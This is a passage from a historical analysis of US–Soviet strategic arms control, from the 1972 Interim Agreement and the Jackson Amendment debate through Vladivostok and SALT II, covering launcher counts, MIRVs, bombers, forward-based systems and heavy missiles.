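The administration defended the smaller American number mainly by pointing out that only the Soviet Union was adding launchers. The freeze cancelled no American programme. The next American missile submarine, later named Trident, was years from ready, and Kissinger told Nixon on the June tape that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ruled out a crash submarine programme after three meetings. On this view, the only launchers the freeze might have prevented were Soviet ones.

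Some officials expected the argument to fail with the public. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, quotes Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress and thought the argument would persuade only the most sophisticated 5 per cent of Americans. He expected the rest to ask why the country did not have a building programme if it needed one. That is a fair question about policy in the 1960s, when the United States stopped at 1,054 ICBM launchers, but it is not evidence that refusing to sign in 1972 would have produced any additional launchers by 1977.

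Van Cleave preferred a more damaging comparison, with the balance when the talks began. In November 1969 the Soviet Union had about 1,040 ICBM launchers, roughly as many as the United States, and was only starting to deploy modern missile submarines. By May 1971, according to press reports, it had about 1,450 ICBM launchers and 400 submarine launchers in service or under construction. A year later the figures were about 1,618 and, by the Protocol's count, 740. The American force had hardly changed. Measured against the forecast, the agreement stopped the gap from growing, but almost all of it had opened during the talks.

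These counts partly support both sides in the dispute over the forecast. They imply about 170 new ICBM launchers in the last year before the signing, down from about 270 per year earlier in the talks. The administration's warning of 200 a year for another five years was therefore somewhat above the latest pace.

The United States had scaled back its demands as the Soviet force grew. In April 1970, according to Kieninger, it proposed an equal ceiling of 1,710 launchers, the number it then had, followed by cuts of 100 launchers a year for seven years. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the proposal left out American aircraft based in Europe and Asia. The 1972 agreement kept the ceiling of 1,710 for the United States but allowed the Soviet Union 648 more.

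Van Cleave thought poor bargaining was largely responsible. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973) prints his testimony at a second hearing on the same day in July 1972. "We negotiated with ourselves", he told the senators. American agencies fought out a compromise in Washington, then presented it to Moscow as a nearly final position that left little to concede. The Soviet delegation repeated its principles and waited. Van Cleave argued that each delay brought a better offer because the Americans kept signalling that they urgently wanted an agreement.

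The account is plausible, but it probably overstates the importance of negotiating technique. President Lyndon Johnson had offered a freeze in 1964, when the United States was far ahead, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. Kieninger finds that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate only after they had caught up. A freeze at 1969 levels would have left them behind in submarines, so they might well have rejected that too. A more patient American delegation would still have had no launcher programme to trade. Kissinger told the National Security Council in 1973 that the United States got the agreement only because it had an ABM programme under way. The Soviet Union wanted to stop American defences, and the United States made limits on offensive missiles one of its conditions.

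The freeze ended the construction of new Soviet silos, but Soviet factories could keep producing missiles to replace those in existing ones. James Schlesinger, the director of the CIA, told the council that the 1972 agreements had slowed the expansion of Soviet forces, which was true of launchers. Article IV, however, allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. Jackson asked Van Cleave whether putting a new missile into each of the 313 heavy silos within five years would differ much from what the Soviet Union could do without an agreement. Van Cleave replied that the two were virtually the same, since such a programme would slightly exceed the past rate of heavy missile deployment. He also agreed that replacing the heavy SS-9s and the lighter SS-11s together could occupy nearly all of Soviet ICBM production.

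### Bombers and bases

The launcher totals also left out forces in which the United States led, as defenders of the agreement repeatedly pointed out. Kissinger's figures from early 1973 gave the United States 550 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union 140. Adding these to the missile launchers brings the totals to 2,260 and about 2,500, and reduces the Soviet lead from 649 to about 240. The American figure included 110 bombers in storage, and without them the lead is about 350. The White House notes of 1972 counted 450 American bombers and 190 Soviet ones, which makes the lead 388. The American advantage in bombers therefore offset between two-fifths and nearly two-thirds of the Soviet lead in launchers, depending on which aircraft are counted.

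The critics could answer that a bomber is a poor substitute for a missile. It takes hours to reach its target and then has to get through air defences, and the Soviet Union had many interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Kissinger partly agreed. He told the council that bomber payload was useful for retaliation while missile throw-weight could be used for a first strike, so adding the two would make the forces look more equal than they were. But a country that mainly wants to deter an attack needs weapons for retaliation. Schlesinger thought the Soviet Union's enormous spending on air defence showed how seriously it took the American bombers.

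Soviet officials regarded their larger submarine allowance as compensation for American bases and allies. Nine days before the signing, Vladimir Semenov, their chief delegate, stated that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers, including the 41 American boats. The Soviet Union claimed the right to match any increase beyond the submarines the allies already had or were building. Semenov added that the agreement "only partially compensates" for the imbalance in submarine deployment, and that a later agreement should remove American missile submarine bases abroad. Gerard Smith, the chief American delegate, rejected this reasoning twice, the second time on the day of the signing.

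Smith had good reason to reject it, because a right to match allied submarines would have tied the Soviet ceiling to British and French decisions. But the White House made a similar argument when it defended the agreement at home. In its notes, it claimed that forward bases gave American submarines wider coverage of targets, and that the boats were quieter and spent more of their time within range. Each government told its own side that numbers and geography offset each other, but the two did not agree on how much.

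The geographical advantage also depended on the range of the missiles. A submarine that has to cross an ocean before it can fire benefits greatly from a base on the far side, while one that can fire from near home does not need it. According to the White House notes of May 1972, the Soviet Union was developing a missile with a range of 3,000 nautical miles. By early 1973, Schlesinger reported, it had tested its new submarine missile to about 4,300 miles, roughly the range the Americans hoped to get from Trident. The agreement did nothing to slow this work, so the geographical advantage could shrink while the Soviet Union kept its extra launchers for as long as the freeze lasted.

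### The lead in warheads

The most important item the agreement left out was the MIRV. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Governor Ronald Reagan of California in June 1972 that the 1,710 American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union thus had 38 per cent more launchers but 37 per cent fewer warheads. Kissinger later described the bargain as a Soviet advantage in quantity in exchange for an American advantage in quality.

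The American lead was temporary, because the Soviet Union could develop MIRVs too and had larger missiles to carry them. Smith had seen the danger in 1969, when he also headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no new launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. His agency calculated that 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 accurate warheads against the American Minuteman silos, and thought the Soviet Union could have such missiles by 1978. Smith warned Nixon that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon did not let him put the proposal to the Soviet Union.

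In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, but not on producing them, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union countered with a ban on production and deployment, but not testing, that allowed no inspectors. Each proposal favored the country that made it. American engineers had been testing MIRVs since August 1968 and would finish in the summer of 1970, while Soviet engineers had not yet begun, so a ban on testing would have hurt the United States little and frozen its lead in knowledge.

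Kieninger argues that the White House designed its offer to fail. The notes of 1972 give a more innocent explanation, that testing and deployment were the easiest activities to verify and that the Soviet Union had turned the idea down. The record supports Kieninger's account of what Nixon wanted. In October 1969 the President called MIRVs the only issue "we really want to hold the line on", and his delegation had orders not to raise them in the first talks. Several of the government's scientific advisers believed that the United States could verify a ban without inspectors. This does not establish that Moscow would have accepted a more serious proposal, and Kieninger concedes that its response to Smith's plan is unknowable.

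In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last throughout the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The agreement confined competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage. At the council meeting of early 1973, Schlesinger reported that the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV. He expected deployment to begin about two and a half years after the first tests, and probably later. The tests began that summer, and MIRVed missiles entered service in 1974. The Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs.

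Kissinger's prediction may still have been right as he worded it. Three years at 500 a year would have added 1,500 warheads to the 3,700 in Haig's letter, for a total of 5,200. That is fewer than the 5,900 on the American side, which could also add more. But he misjudged how long the lead would remain useful, especially for bargaining. By March 1973 he was telling the chief American negotiator for the next agreement that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem". In May he proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position was so cynical he was embarrassed to present it.

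In March 1974 he tried to write the original exchange into a treaty, with more launchers for the Soviet Union and more MIRVed missiles for the United States. Brezhnev insisted on equal MIRV limits. The Soviet Union already had more launchers and was about to have MIRVs as well, so it had no reason to accept a lower limit on them. An advantage left out of one agreement is hard to write into a later one once the other side has begun to catch up.

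The size of Soviet missiles made this more serious. Schlesinger put the Soviet lead in ICBM throw-weight at four to one and thought the Soviets would most likely put 12 warheads on each large missile and three on each small one. Even with the freeze on heavy launchers, the 313 heavy missiles alone could carry 3,756 warheads at 12 apiece, more than three for every American silo.

Light missiles also grew. According to *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a critical review by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, the SS-19, which began to replace the SS-11 in 1974, was over 60 per cent larger in volume. The United States had proposed 79 cubic metres as the dividing line between light and heavy missiles. When the Soviet Union declined, the Americans could only announce their own definition, which did not bind anyone else. The agreed limit on silos was a weak substitute, because a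 silo 15 per cent wider and deeper has about 52 per cent more volume, and engineers can also fit a larger missile into the same silo by using the space better.

### The five-year term

Defenders of the agreement could reply that it was only a stopgap. It expired after five years, and Article VII provided that its terms would not prejudice the next agreement. Smith had formally warned that without more complete limits on offensive weapons by then, the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. Trident, the new B-1 bomber and better missile defences would be nearly ready as the freeze ended, and the White House expected them to strengthen its position.

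Van Cleave asked why the Soviet Union would give up in the second round of talks what it had gained, or refused to give up, in the first. He accepted that the agreement might be a tolerable gamble if it led quickly to a better one, but saw little sign that it would. He thought the United States would gain real leverage only by pressing ahead with new weapons.

He was right about the heavy missiles. The United States pressed the Soviet Union for years to reduce them and eventually dropped the demand. The promised leverage also shrank. The Heritage Foundation found that, of the programmes Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had told senators were necessary under the agreement, only Trident was still viable when its term ended in 1977. The short term did limit the harm in a different way, because the unequal launcher totals did not become the starting point for the next treaty. Soon after the signing,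 Jackson persuaded Congress to demand equality in any future agreement, and in 1974 Brezhnev accepted equal totals.

### What the two sides gained

The agreement gave the Soviet Union a lead in launchers that the United States formally accepted, and it stopped a Soviet buildup that the United States could not have matched for several years. The American gain depends on the forecast of what the Soviet Union would otherwise have built, and may have been modest. The Soviet gain was mostly political, since an extra 648 launchers mattered less than what the missiles could do, but both governments cared about political effects. By early 1973 Kissinger was telling the National Security Council that the next agreement could not contain serious inequalities in delivery vehicles, because other countries would conclude that the United States was inferior. Van Cleave had made much the same objection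 to the Interim Agreement.

The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads or accuracy, which helped the United States first and the Soviet Union later. At the council meeting, Nixon made clear he wanted no restraint beyond what the agreement required: "We should test everything we need." The Soviet Union shared this view, and its larger missiles let it benefit more from the missing limits once its engineers had caught up. Better accuracy then made fixed silos on both sides easier to destroy.

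The replacement rule made this worse for the United States. Only launchers of types deployed before 1964 could be replaced with submarine launchers, which included the 54 Titans but none of the 1,000 Minutemen. The ABM Treaty ruled out a large defence of the silos, and the Americans had said they would regard mobile missiles as contrary to the agreement's purpose. As Van Cleave complained, the United States had agreed to keep most of its land-based missiles in place just as they were becoming vulnerable.

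The omission of bombers favoured the United States throughout the five years. The country kept its lead in bombers without having to accept fewer missile launchers in return. It was also free to replace its ageing B-52s with as many B-1s as it could afford, though President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977.

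## The demand for equal ceilings: the Jackson Amendment and what followed

The Interim Agreement needed the approval of Congress, and Senator Henry Jackson used the occasion to set terms for the next agreement. Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, was liberal on domestic questions and supported large defence budgets. In the summer of 1972 he proposed an amendment in which Congress would ask the President not to accept unequal limits again, while leaving the Interim Agreement itself unchanged.

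### The wording and the votes

The Congressional Record (1972) for 14 September gives the text that Jackson put to the Senate. The central clause recognises the principle of equality in the ABM Treaty and "urges and requests the President" to seek a treaty that allows the United States "levels of intercontinental strategic forces" at least as high as those it allows the Soviet Union.

Another clause warns that the country's supreme national interests could be in jeopardy if five years passed without a fuller agreement and American nuclear forces became vulnerable. The last clause states that the success of the agreements depends on a vigorous programme of weapons research and modernisation. Jackson accepted two small changes to this clause. Senators Jacob Javits and Charles Mathias objected that a programme "leading to" a prudent strategic posture implied that the country did not have one,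 so the phrase became "as required by". Senators Alan Cranston and Robert Taft added "under present world conditions", hoping that the need would one day pass.

The amendment became part of a law, but it was only a request. *Public Law 92-448* (U.S. Congress, 1972) opens by endorsing a declaration that Nixon and Brezhnev had signed in Moscow, in which both governments accepted the principle of equality and renounced attempts to gain a one-sided advantage. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and led the opposition to Jackson, told the Senate that its votes bound nobody and the President would do as he pleased. Senator Ernest Hollings, a supporter, regretted that the amendment was only advisory.

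The amendment's practical force came from the Senate's power to reject the next agreement. That agreement would be a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators could defeat it even if all 100 voted. Jackson's amendment had 44 sponsors, and Javits, who opposed it, pointed out that anyone who voted for it was also committing himself to a policy. According to *SALT II*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense history, senior officials regarded Jackson as the key figure in the Senate, and Nixon let him choose the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the talks.

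Before the final vote the Senate rejected three alternatives, each of which would have replaced or loosened Jackson's definition of equality.

| Proposal | What it would have done | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulbright | Called for talks based on "overall equality, parity, and sufficiency" | 38 | 48 |
| Symington | Removed the word "intercontinental" | 38 | 51 |
| Muskie | Asked for overall equality in nuclear strength and a sufficient American defence | 35 | 55 |
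| Jackson, with the small changes | Asked for limits on intercontinental forces no lower than the Soviet ones | 56 | 35 |

Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, lists the 56 to 35 result as a key vote (*92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). The Senate passed the whole resolution by 88 to 2 the same day, according to Voteview. The House had already approved the agreement without Jackson's language, but it then accepted the Senate's version on 25 September by 308 to 4 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*). President Nixon signed the resolution five days later. He praised the support of both parties and did not mention the amendment (Nixon, 1972, *Remarks on Signing a Joint Resolution Approving the Interim Agreement*).

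The lopsided final votes are poor evidence of support for equal ceilings, because Jackson's opponents also wanted the Interim Agreement approved. Senator Edmund Muskie voted for the resolution while saying he strongly opposed the amendment in it. There was also less agreement on what Jackson meant than the 56 votes suggest, since seven of those senators had voted earlier in the day for at least one alternative he opposed.

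### Why the White House supported it

The administration had said all summer that American technology made up for having fewer launchers. Kissinger had pointed to a two-to-one lead in warheads, and Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had told the Foreign Relations Committee that American technology was 18 to 24 months ahead. It was odd for the same officials to support Jackson's amendment, since he thought such leads should not count.

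The two positions are consistent if the lead was temporary. A two-year lead offers some reassurance in a five-year agreement, especially if the country keeps working to extend that lead, but very little in a permanent treaty.

Senators suspected the White House of less respectable motives. John Pastore, a Democrat who voted with Jackson, thought it knew it had "picked up the short end of the stick" and did not want to admit it. Muskie thought Nixon was trying to sell the agreement to the right wing of his party. Both could cite the defence budget to support their suspicions. Pastore recalled officials telling senators at the White House that, without the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, the country would be at a disadvantage in five years. Jackson's last clause, on research and modernisation, helped the administration request such weapons.

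There is also a simpler explanation, which is that Jackson was asking the President to seek something the President's own negotiators meant to seek. Officials were preparing for the next round of talks while Congress was debating the amendment, and according to the Department of Defense history, they had settled on equal totals as their basic position by the time the round opened.

The White House supported the amendment's wording but reserved the right to interpret it. On 9 August its press secretary, Ronald Ziegler, said that it did not endorse Jackson's view that American nuclear forces in Europe should stay out of the calculation, and that the negotiators would deal with that question. Senator William Saxbe preferred Fulbright's wording but voted for Jackson's after White House representatives assured him that it would make no material difference to the talks.

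### Jackson's argument

Jackson argued that having better missiles did not justify the United States accepting fewer launchers. In his words, "We must not base our security on an ephemeral advantage". A treaty could guarantee a ceiling on launchers for as long as it lasted, since each country could count the other's launchers from satellites. But the American lead in technology would last only until the Soviet Union caught up, as it always had when it thought the matter important. The United States would therefore be accepting a permanent Soviet advantage in return for a temporary American one.

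By the 1972 figures, the 1,710 American missiles were to carry about 5,900 warheads, or roughly 3.5 each. If the Soviet Union reached the same average on its 2,358 missiles, it would have more than 8,100 warheads. The American lead would become a Soviet lead of about 2,200, without either country adding a launcher. Larger Soviet missiles could widen that lead further.

Hollings, who had practised law, put the same idea in terms of contracts. A court would not let a party justify a bad contract by pointing to benefits that the contract did not mention, and the Interim Agreement did not mention American warheads, bombers or bases. He also argued that when the next negotiators came to limit the weapons left out in 1972, they would have to insist on American superiority in those weapons to make up for the inequality already agreed. Kissinger tried this with MIRVs in March 1974, and Brezhnev refused.

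Jackson applied the argument to overseas bases as well. The United States had recently lost its bases in France and Libya, and its bases in Iceland were now in doubt. If a treaty allowed it fewer missiles because it had bases near the Soviet Union, it could lose the bases and still be bound by the lower limit.

Another premise was that visible inferiority harms a country politically even if it has no effect on the outcome of a war. Senator Clifford Hansen said that equal limits were the only formula an ordinary citizen would readily consider. Hollings wondered whether the United States could still make the Soviet Union withdraw missiles from Cuba, as President John F. Kennedy had done in 1962. The Department of Defense history credits that outcome to stronger conventional forces in the area as well as to nuclear superiority, so nobody can say how much the missile count contributed. But the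 premise depends only on governments paying attention to the count, and by 1973 Kissinger thought they did.

Jackson concluded from these premises that a permanent treaty must set equal limits. His model was the ABM Treaty, which allowed both countries the same number of sites, interceptors and radars. He noted that the Soviet Union had insisted on equality in that treaty.

The conclusion does not quite follow. The premises show that a country should not accept a lower limit in return for an advantage outside the treaty, but they do not rule out a treaty that gives one side more launchers and the other more MIRVed missiles, with both leads written into the text. Jackson rejected such a treaty because he thought nobody could verify limits on quality, since the United States could not tell how many warheads a Soviet missile carried or how accurate it was. He was right about accuracy, which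 SALT II never limited. But MIRVs proved easier to limit than he had supposed, provided that both sides agreed on the limit. Under SALT II, once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every launcher for that type counted as a MIRV launcher, whatever was actually inside it.

### The opponents' replies

Fulbright thought the numerical differences that concerned Jackson no longer mattered. The weapons were meant to deter an attack, and in his view a country needed only enough of them to do unacceptable damage in reply. Robert McNamara, as Secretary of Defense, had told Congress in 1968 that the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry would be enough. He estimated that 400 megatons delivered on target would do more than this, destroying 76 per cent of industry, and that four times as much would raise the figure to 77 per cent. John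 Stennis, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the missiles from ten Poseidon submarines could destroy nearly three-quarters of Soviet industry. The United States had 41 missile submarines. On these figures, a Soviet lead of several hundred launchers made almost no difference to the American ability to deter an attack.

Senator Sam Ervin answered with the example of Pearl Harbor. He said the United States had the greatest navy on earth the day before the Japanese attack and practically none the day after. His point was that what counts is the force that survives. Fulbright replied that the Soviet Union did not know where the submarines were and could not sink them all by surprise. Fulbright had the stronger argument as long as the question was whether the United States could retaliate against cities. The later argument about heavy missiles was about whether it could do anything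 other than that.

Muskie objected to requiring equality in one kind of weapon when the two countries had chosen different kinds. He argued that if the United States insisted on matching numbers, either the talks would fail or both sides would build until they were equal in everything. He called the amendment "a prescription for an accelerated arms race". Jackson expected the opposite, and described equal limits as a "golden opportunity" for the Soviet Union to come down to the American level. But the amendment only forbade an American limit lower than the Soviet one. It did not say how high an equal limit should be, and it was easier to get Soviet agreement to a high figure than to a low one.

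Muskie also pointed out that the administration could never have obtained the Interim Agreement under Jackson's rule, and argued that senators who believed in the rule should therefore vote against the agreement. Hollings agreed and announced that he would. Most of Jackson's supporters took the easier position that inequality was tolerable for five years but no longer.

Other opponents predicted that the amendment would wreck the next negotiation. Cranston had just spent a week in Moscow and reported that everyone with an opinion was worried about the amendment, including Georgy Arbatov, the leading Soviet specialist on the United States. This was weak evidence, since most of the people Cranston had spoken to were American diplomats and journalists. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force, said there was "no chance whatever" of a meaningful agreement if the word "intercontinental"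 stayed in. The word stayed in, but the talks resumed two months later, and in 1974 Brezhnev accepted equal totals that excluded American aircraft in Europe.

### What had to be equal

The amendment referred to "levels" of forces but did not define how to measure them. Jackson told the Senate he meant ICBMs, submarine missiles and intercontinental bombers, with some allowance for size or throw-weight, and that each country could choose its own mix. But the text did not mention throw-weight, and other supporters had different ideas. Ervin thought the United States should not accept a lower limit in any of the three categories. Stennis, one of the sponsors, wanted to count warheads and destructive power as well as launchers. Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican, would have preferred overall equality and voted for Jackson's wording because it was vague enough to allow that.

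These readings led to very different treaties. An equal limit on the combined number of missiles and bombers would eliminate a Soviet lead of a few hundred. Equal throw-weight would require the Soviet Union to scrap or replace much of its ICBM force, which had about four times the American capacity. Equal warhead numbers would require the United States to cut its warheads or let the Soviet Union catch up. Under Ervin's reading, the Soviet Union would lose its extra missiles but presumably gain the right to build as many bombers as the United States had. The Senate had chosen the principle of equality by a clear majority, but most of the bargaining remained to be done.

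Muskie tried to settle the matter with a longer version of his amendment, which listed delivery vehicles, warheads, accuracy, throw-weight, explosive power, reliability, geography and survivability, among other things. Inequality in any one of them would be acceptable if the overall balance was equal. Jackson asked how anybody could negotiate such a treaty, and whether "deliverable" warheads meant those available before or after a surprise attack. A full list describes the balance better than a count of launchers does, but unless the items are weighted, a negotiator cannot use it to judge whether an offer is fair, and each side can claim to be behind by stressing what it lacks.

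### Aircraft in Europe and at sea

The sharpest disagreement was over forward-based systems, the negotiators' term for American nuclear weapons stationed where they could reach the Soviet Union without crossing an ocean. They included fighter-bombers at bases in Europe and Asia and aircraft on carriers. Symington wanted to delete "intercontinental" so that these weapons would count.

Symington had visited a base where each pilot had a target city. He said American fighters could reach Moscow with at most one refuelling, carrying bombs many times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima. He added that the United States had 14 large carriers, and that Jackson would surely count Soviet carriers if they could destroy American cities. Senator Frank Church compared the amendment to a scale on which each side placed only some of its weapons. He argued that it left off those in which the United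 States was ahead, and so produced inequality in the name of equality.

Jackson replied that "perhaps a few tens" of the aircraft in Europe could survive a Soviet attack and then hit Soviet targets. Most of the American nuclear weapons abroad were mines, artillery shells and air-defence warheads. The aircraft stood on about 40 bases, which Soviet missiles could destroy first. Their main job was to fight a conventional war, and removing them would weaken the defence of Europe. Jackson also argued that the United States should not bargain over its allies' protection without including them in the talks. He wanted to deal with these weapons in separate talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, which would also cover Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers.

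Senator Symington counted the aircraft that could reach the Soviet Union on an ordinary day, while Senator Jackson counted only those that would survive a surprise attack. Symington noticed that Jackson did not apply this test to missiles, and asked whether he would also stop counting American ICBMs if they became vulnerable to the Soviet SS-9. Jackson had no good answer, because the complaint about the Interim Agreement depended on counting launchers before an attack.

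Jackson had a stronger argument about the aircraft's other duties. Fighter-bombers, unlike missile silos, are useful in a conventional war, so a nuclear treaty that limited them would also have changed the conventional military balance in Europe. His definition also left out some Soviet weapons; Hollings mentioned about 700 medium-range bombers. Leaving out both sides' regional weapons was somewhat symmetrical, although the Soviet ones mostly threatened America's allies and the American ones threatened the Soviet Union itself.

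Before the next talks opened, the Verification Panel, a committee of officials chaired by Kissinger, considered four ways of handling the Soviet demand to include the forward-based systems. According to the Department of Defense history, the United States could refuse to discuss them until the main limits were settled, promise not to build them up in ways that undermined the treaty, offer token measures, or insist on counting every Soviet weapon that threatened American forces or bases. Kissinger disliked the last option because it would concede that the treaty should cover such weapons. American officials who had used the forward bases to defend the Interim Agreement in Congress were now trying to keep them out of the next treaty.

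### Equal aggregates or offsetting asymmetries

The second round of SALT opened in Geneva on 21 November 1972. The United States sought an equal total for ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers combined, with "freedom to mix", meaning that each country could divide its total among the three as it liked. This partly met Muskie's objection, because two countries with different forces could have the same total without having the same number of each weapon.

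Agreeing on equality still left the number undecided. The Verification Panel considered about 2,200 delivery vehicles (the American level), about 2,500 (the Soviet level), and a reduction to about 1,500. Kissinger thought the Soviet level would be the easiest to negotiate, but doubted that Congress would pay for the new American weapons needed to reach it. The American level would require Soviet cuts that Moscow was unlikely to make on its own. The lowest figure might improve the balance, but the panel had not studied it enough to make an offer.

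The same choice was more extreme for throw-weight. The Soviet Union would readily accept an equal limit at its own level, but that would be of little use to the United States. An equal limit at the American level would eliminate the SS-9 and the replacement that Soviet engineers were developing.

James Schlesinger, who left the CIA to become Secretary of Defense in 1973, thought throw-weight mattered most. He wanted "essential equivalence", meaning rough equality in throw-weight and not just in the number of launchers or warheads. Under Jackson's text, two countries with 1,000 missiles each are equal even if one country's can carry four times the weight. Schlesinger feared that a few hundred large Soviet missiles, with MIRVs and better guidance, might destroy the Minutemen in their silos even if the two sides had equal numbers.

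Fulbright would have answered that the submarines could still retaliate. Schlesinger's department worried about their limited choice of targets, since submarine missiles were too inaccurate, and their warheads too small, to destroy Soviet silos. An American President who had lost the Minutemen could attack Soviet cities, but the remaining Soviet missiles would then destroy American cities. The department wanted a less terrible option, which required accurate land-based missiles that would survive a Soviet attack.

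Other officials found the danger less pressing. Analysts on the National Security Council staff thought the submarines would keep the balance stable even if the Minutemen became vulnerable. The Joint Chiefs judged a successful strike on the Minutemen "extremely difficult, if not impossible", given what they knew about the SS-9. The Air Force considered the threat greatly exaggerated. It had an interest in defending its own missiles, but the Chiefs had technical reasons to doubt Soviet reliability and accuracy. Schlesinger's case was stronger as a forecast for the 1980s than as a description of 1972.

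Kissinger was more interested in what the Soviet Union might accept, and he kept returning to offsetting asymmetries. At a breakfast in the Pentagon on 30 August 1974, he asked Schlesinger whether the delegation could offer the Soviet Union an "edge" in total delivery vehicles in return for an American edge in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger replied that "MIRV's are a lot of crap". His example was the Poseidon submarine missile, which carried several warheads but none that could destroy a hardened silo. A lead in such missiles therefore did not compensate for a Soviet lead in larger ones.

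Kissinger's approach had considerable merit. It fitted the forces that the two countries actually had, so neither would need to build weapons merely to reach equality. Unlike the 1972 bargain, it would put the American advantage in the treaty. But officials could not agree on how many Soviet launchers MIRVed submarine missiles were worth, because they disagreed about what the missiles were for. The missiles were very useful for destroying cities, as Stennis's figures showed, but almost useless for destroying silos.

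An equal aggregate also contains a rate of exchange, though a less obvious one. It counts every delivery vehicle as one, whether it is a B-52 bomber, a single-warhead submarine missile or the largest Soviet ICBM. The rule is arbitrary, but it is easy to state and hard to manipulate, and a senator could defend it to voters.

### What each side dropped at Vladivostok

In November 1974 President Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon that August, met Brezhnev near Vladivostok. They agreed that each country could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Some critics, including Jackson, thought these limits were much too high.

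The Soviet Union gave up the larger launcher total it had held since 1972 and stopped demanding compensation for American forward-based systems and for the British and French nuclear forces. The United States gave up the advantage in MIRVed missiles that Kissinger had sought and stopped pressing the Soviet Union to reduce its heavy missiles. The treaty would set no overall limit on throw-weight. In effect, each side stopped objecting to the weapons that most worried it in return for formally equal numbers.

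The result satisfied the text of the Jackson Amendment, though it gave neither Kissinger nor Schlesinger what he had wanted. It is harder to say how far the amendment caused it. American officials had chosen equal aggregates as their opening position before the talks began, and might have kept to them without Jackson. But Kissinger was ready to depart from them, and any treaty would have needed approval from a Senate that had declared against unequal limits. Since the Senate opposed having fewer launchers than the Soviets, and Brezhnev refused to accept fewer MIRVs than the Americans, equal limits on both were the obvious compromise.

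### Heavy missiles in SALT II

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The treaty set equal main totals for both sides but prohibited building new launchers for heavy ICBMs or converting other launchers to hold them. The Soviet Union had 308 launchers for modern heavy missiles, which now held the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9. The United States had none and could not build any, so the asymmetry frozen in 1972 continued under an agreement based on equal totals.

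SALT II limited the SS-18 to ten warheads, so the 308 missiles could carry 3,080. The United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers. To aim two warheads at each, the Soviet Union would need 2,108 warheads, or 211 missiles, which would leave it 97 heavy missiles and the rest of its force. This assumes the missiles were reliable and accurate enough, which was less doubtful in 1979 than in 1972.

Defenders of the treaty replied that limiting the SS-18 to ten warheads was itself a gain, because the missile was large enough to carry more. The United States could also put ten warheads on the one new type of ICBM the treaty allowed it, and it planned to do so with the MX, which was small enough to count as a light missile. The treaty thus removed much of the benefit of having the larger missile.

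Removing the heavy missiles would also have helped less than the critics implied. SALT II let each country have 820 MIRVed ICBMs. If the Soviet Union filled this quota with its 308 heavy missiles and 512 SS-19s, which could carry six warheads each, it would have 6,152 warheads. With 820 SS-19s and no heavy missiles, it would have 4,920, which is a fifth fewer but still more than four for every American ICBM launcher. The silos were vulnerable because both types of missile were accurate and carried MIRVs, as Schlesinger's department had recognised when it worried about the SS-19 as well as the SS-18.

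The stronger objection was that the treaty gave the two sides unequal rights. When each side can choose its own mix of weapons under an equal total, their holdings of any one type will normally differ. When the treaty was signed, the United States had 573 heavy bombers and the Soviet Union had 156, but the Soviet Union could build more if it made room within its total. The United States had no such freedom with heavy missiles. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, made this one of his main reasons for opposing the treaty.

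One could argue in reply that the United States had never wanted such missiles. Schlesinger had told Ford that the small warheads on the Minutemen were meant to show that the country did not intend to threaten Soviet silos. The Senate had taken a similar view in 1972, on the day it adopted Jackson's amendment. Senator Edward Brooke, alarmed that the House had voted money for a warhead able to destroy hardened targets, proposed a statement that neither country should seek the ability to disarm the other with a first strike. The Senate agreed to it, and a committee of both houses removed the money. The same senators who insisted on limits no lower than the Soviet ones thus also opposed the kind of weapon that made the Soviet heavy missiles dangerous.

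A right to build heavy missiles would have been of little use to a planner who intended to build the MX anyway, but giving it up while the Soviet Union kept it mattered to anyone who shared Jackson's view that inferiority was politically damaging. Both sides could cite the amendment, because SALT II gave the two countries equal "levels" if the word meant the total number of delivery vehicles, but unequal levels if it included throw-weight, as Jackson had told the Senate it should.

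The Senate never voted on SALT II. The START Treaty of 1991 halved the number of Soviet heavy missiles, to 154, and the United States still had none.

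## Ceilings set above existing forces

The easiest way to give two unequal forces the same limit is to set it so high that the stronger side has little to scrap, which leaves the weaker side room to build. Critics object that such a ceiling lets a state build more weapons under an agreement that is supposed to limit them. They add that if the ceiling is also equal, the state below it will come under pressure to build, because everyone can see how far it falls short of its rival.

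This criticism combines permission, justification and causation. A ceiling permits a buildup if it is higher than what a state has or plans to have. Officials use it to justify a buildup if they cite the unused allowance when they ask for money. It causes a buildup only if the state then builds weapons that it would not have built without the agreement. Comparing the ceiling with the state's forces and plans establishes permission, and speeches and budget papers can show justification. Causation is much harder to establish. The same distinctions apply to any limit that starts above current practice, such as a cap on AI training set above the largest existing runs.

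### American and Soviet forces in 1974

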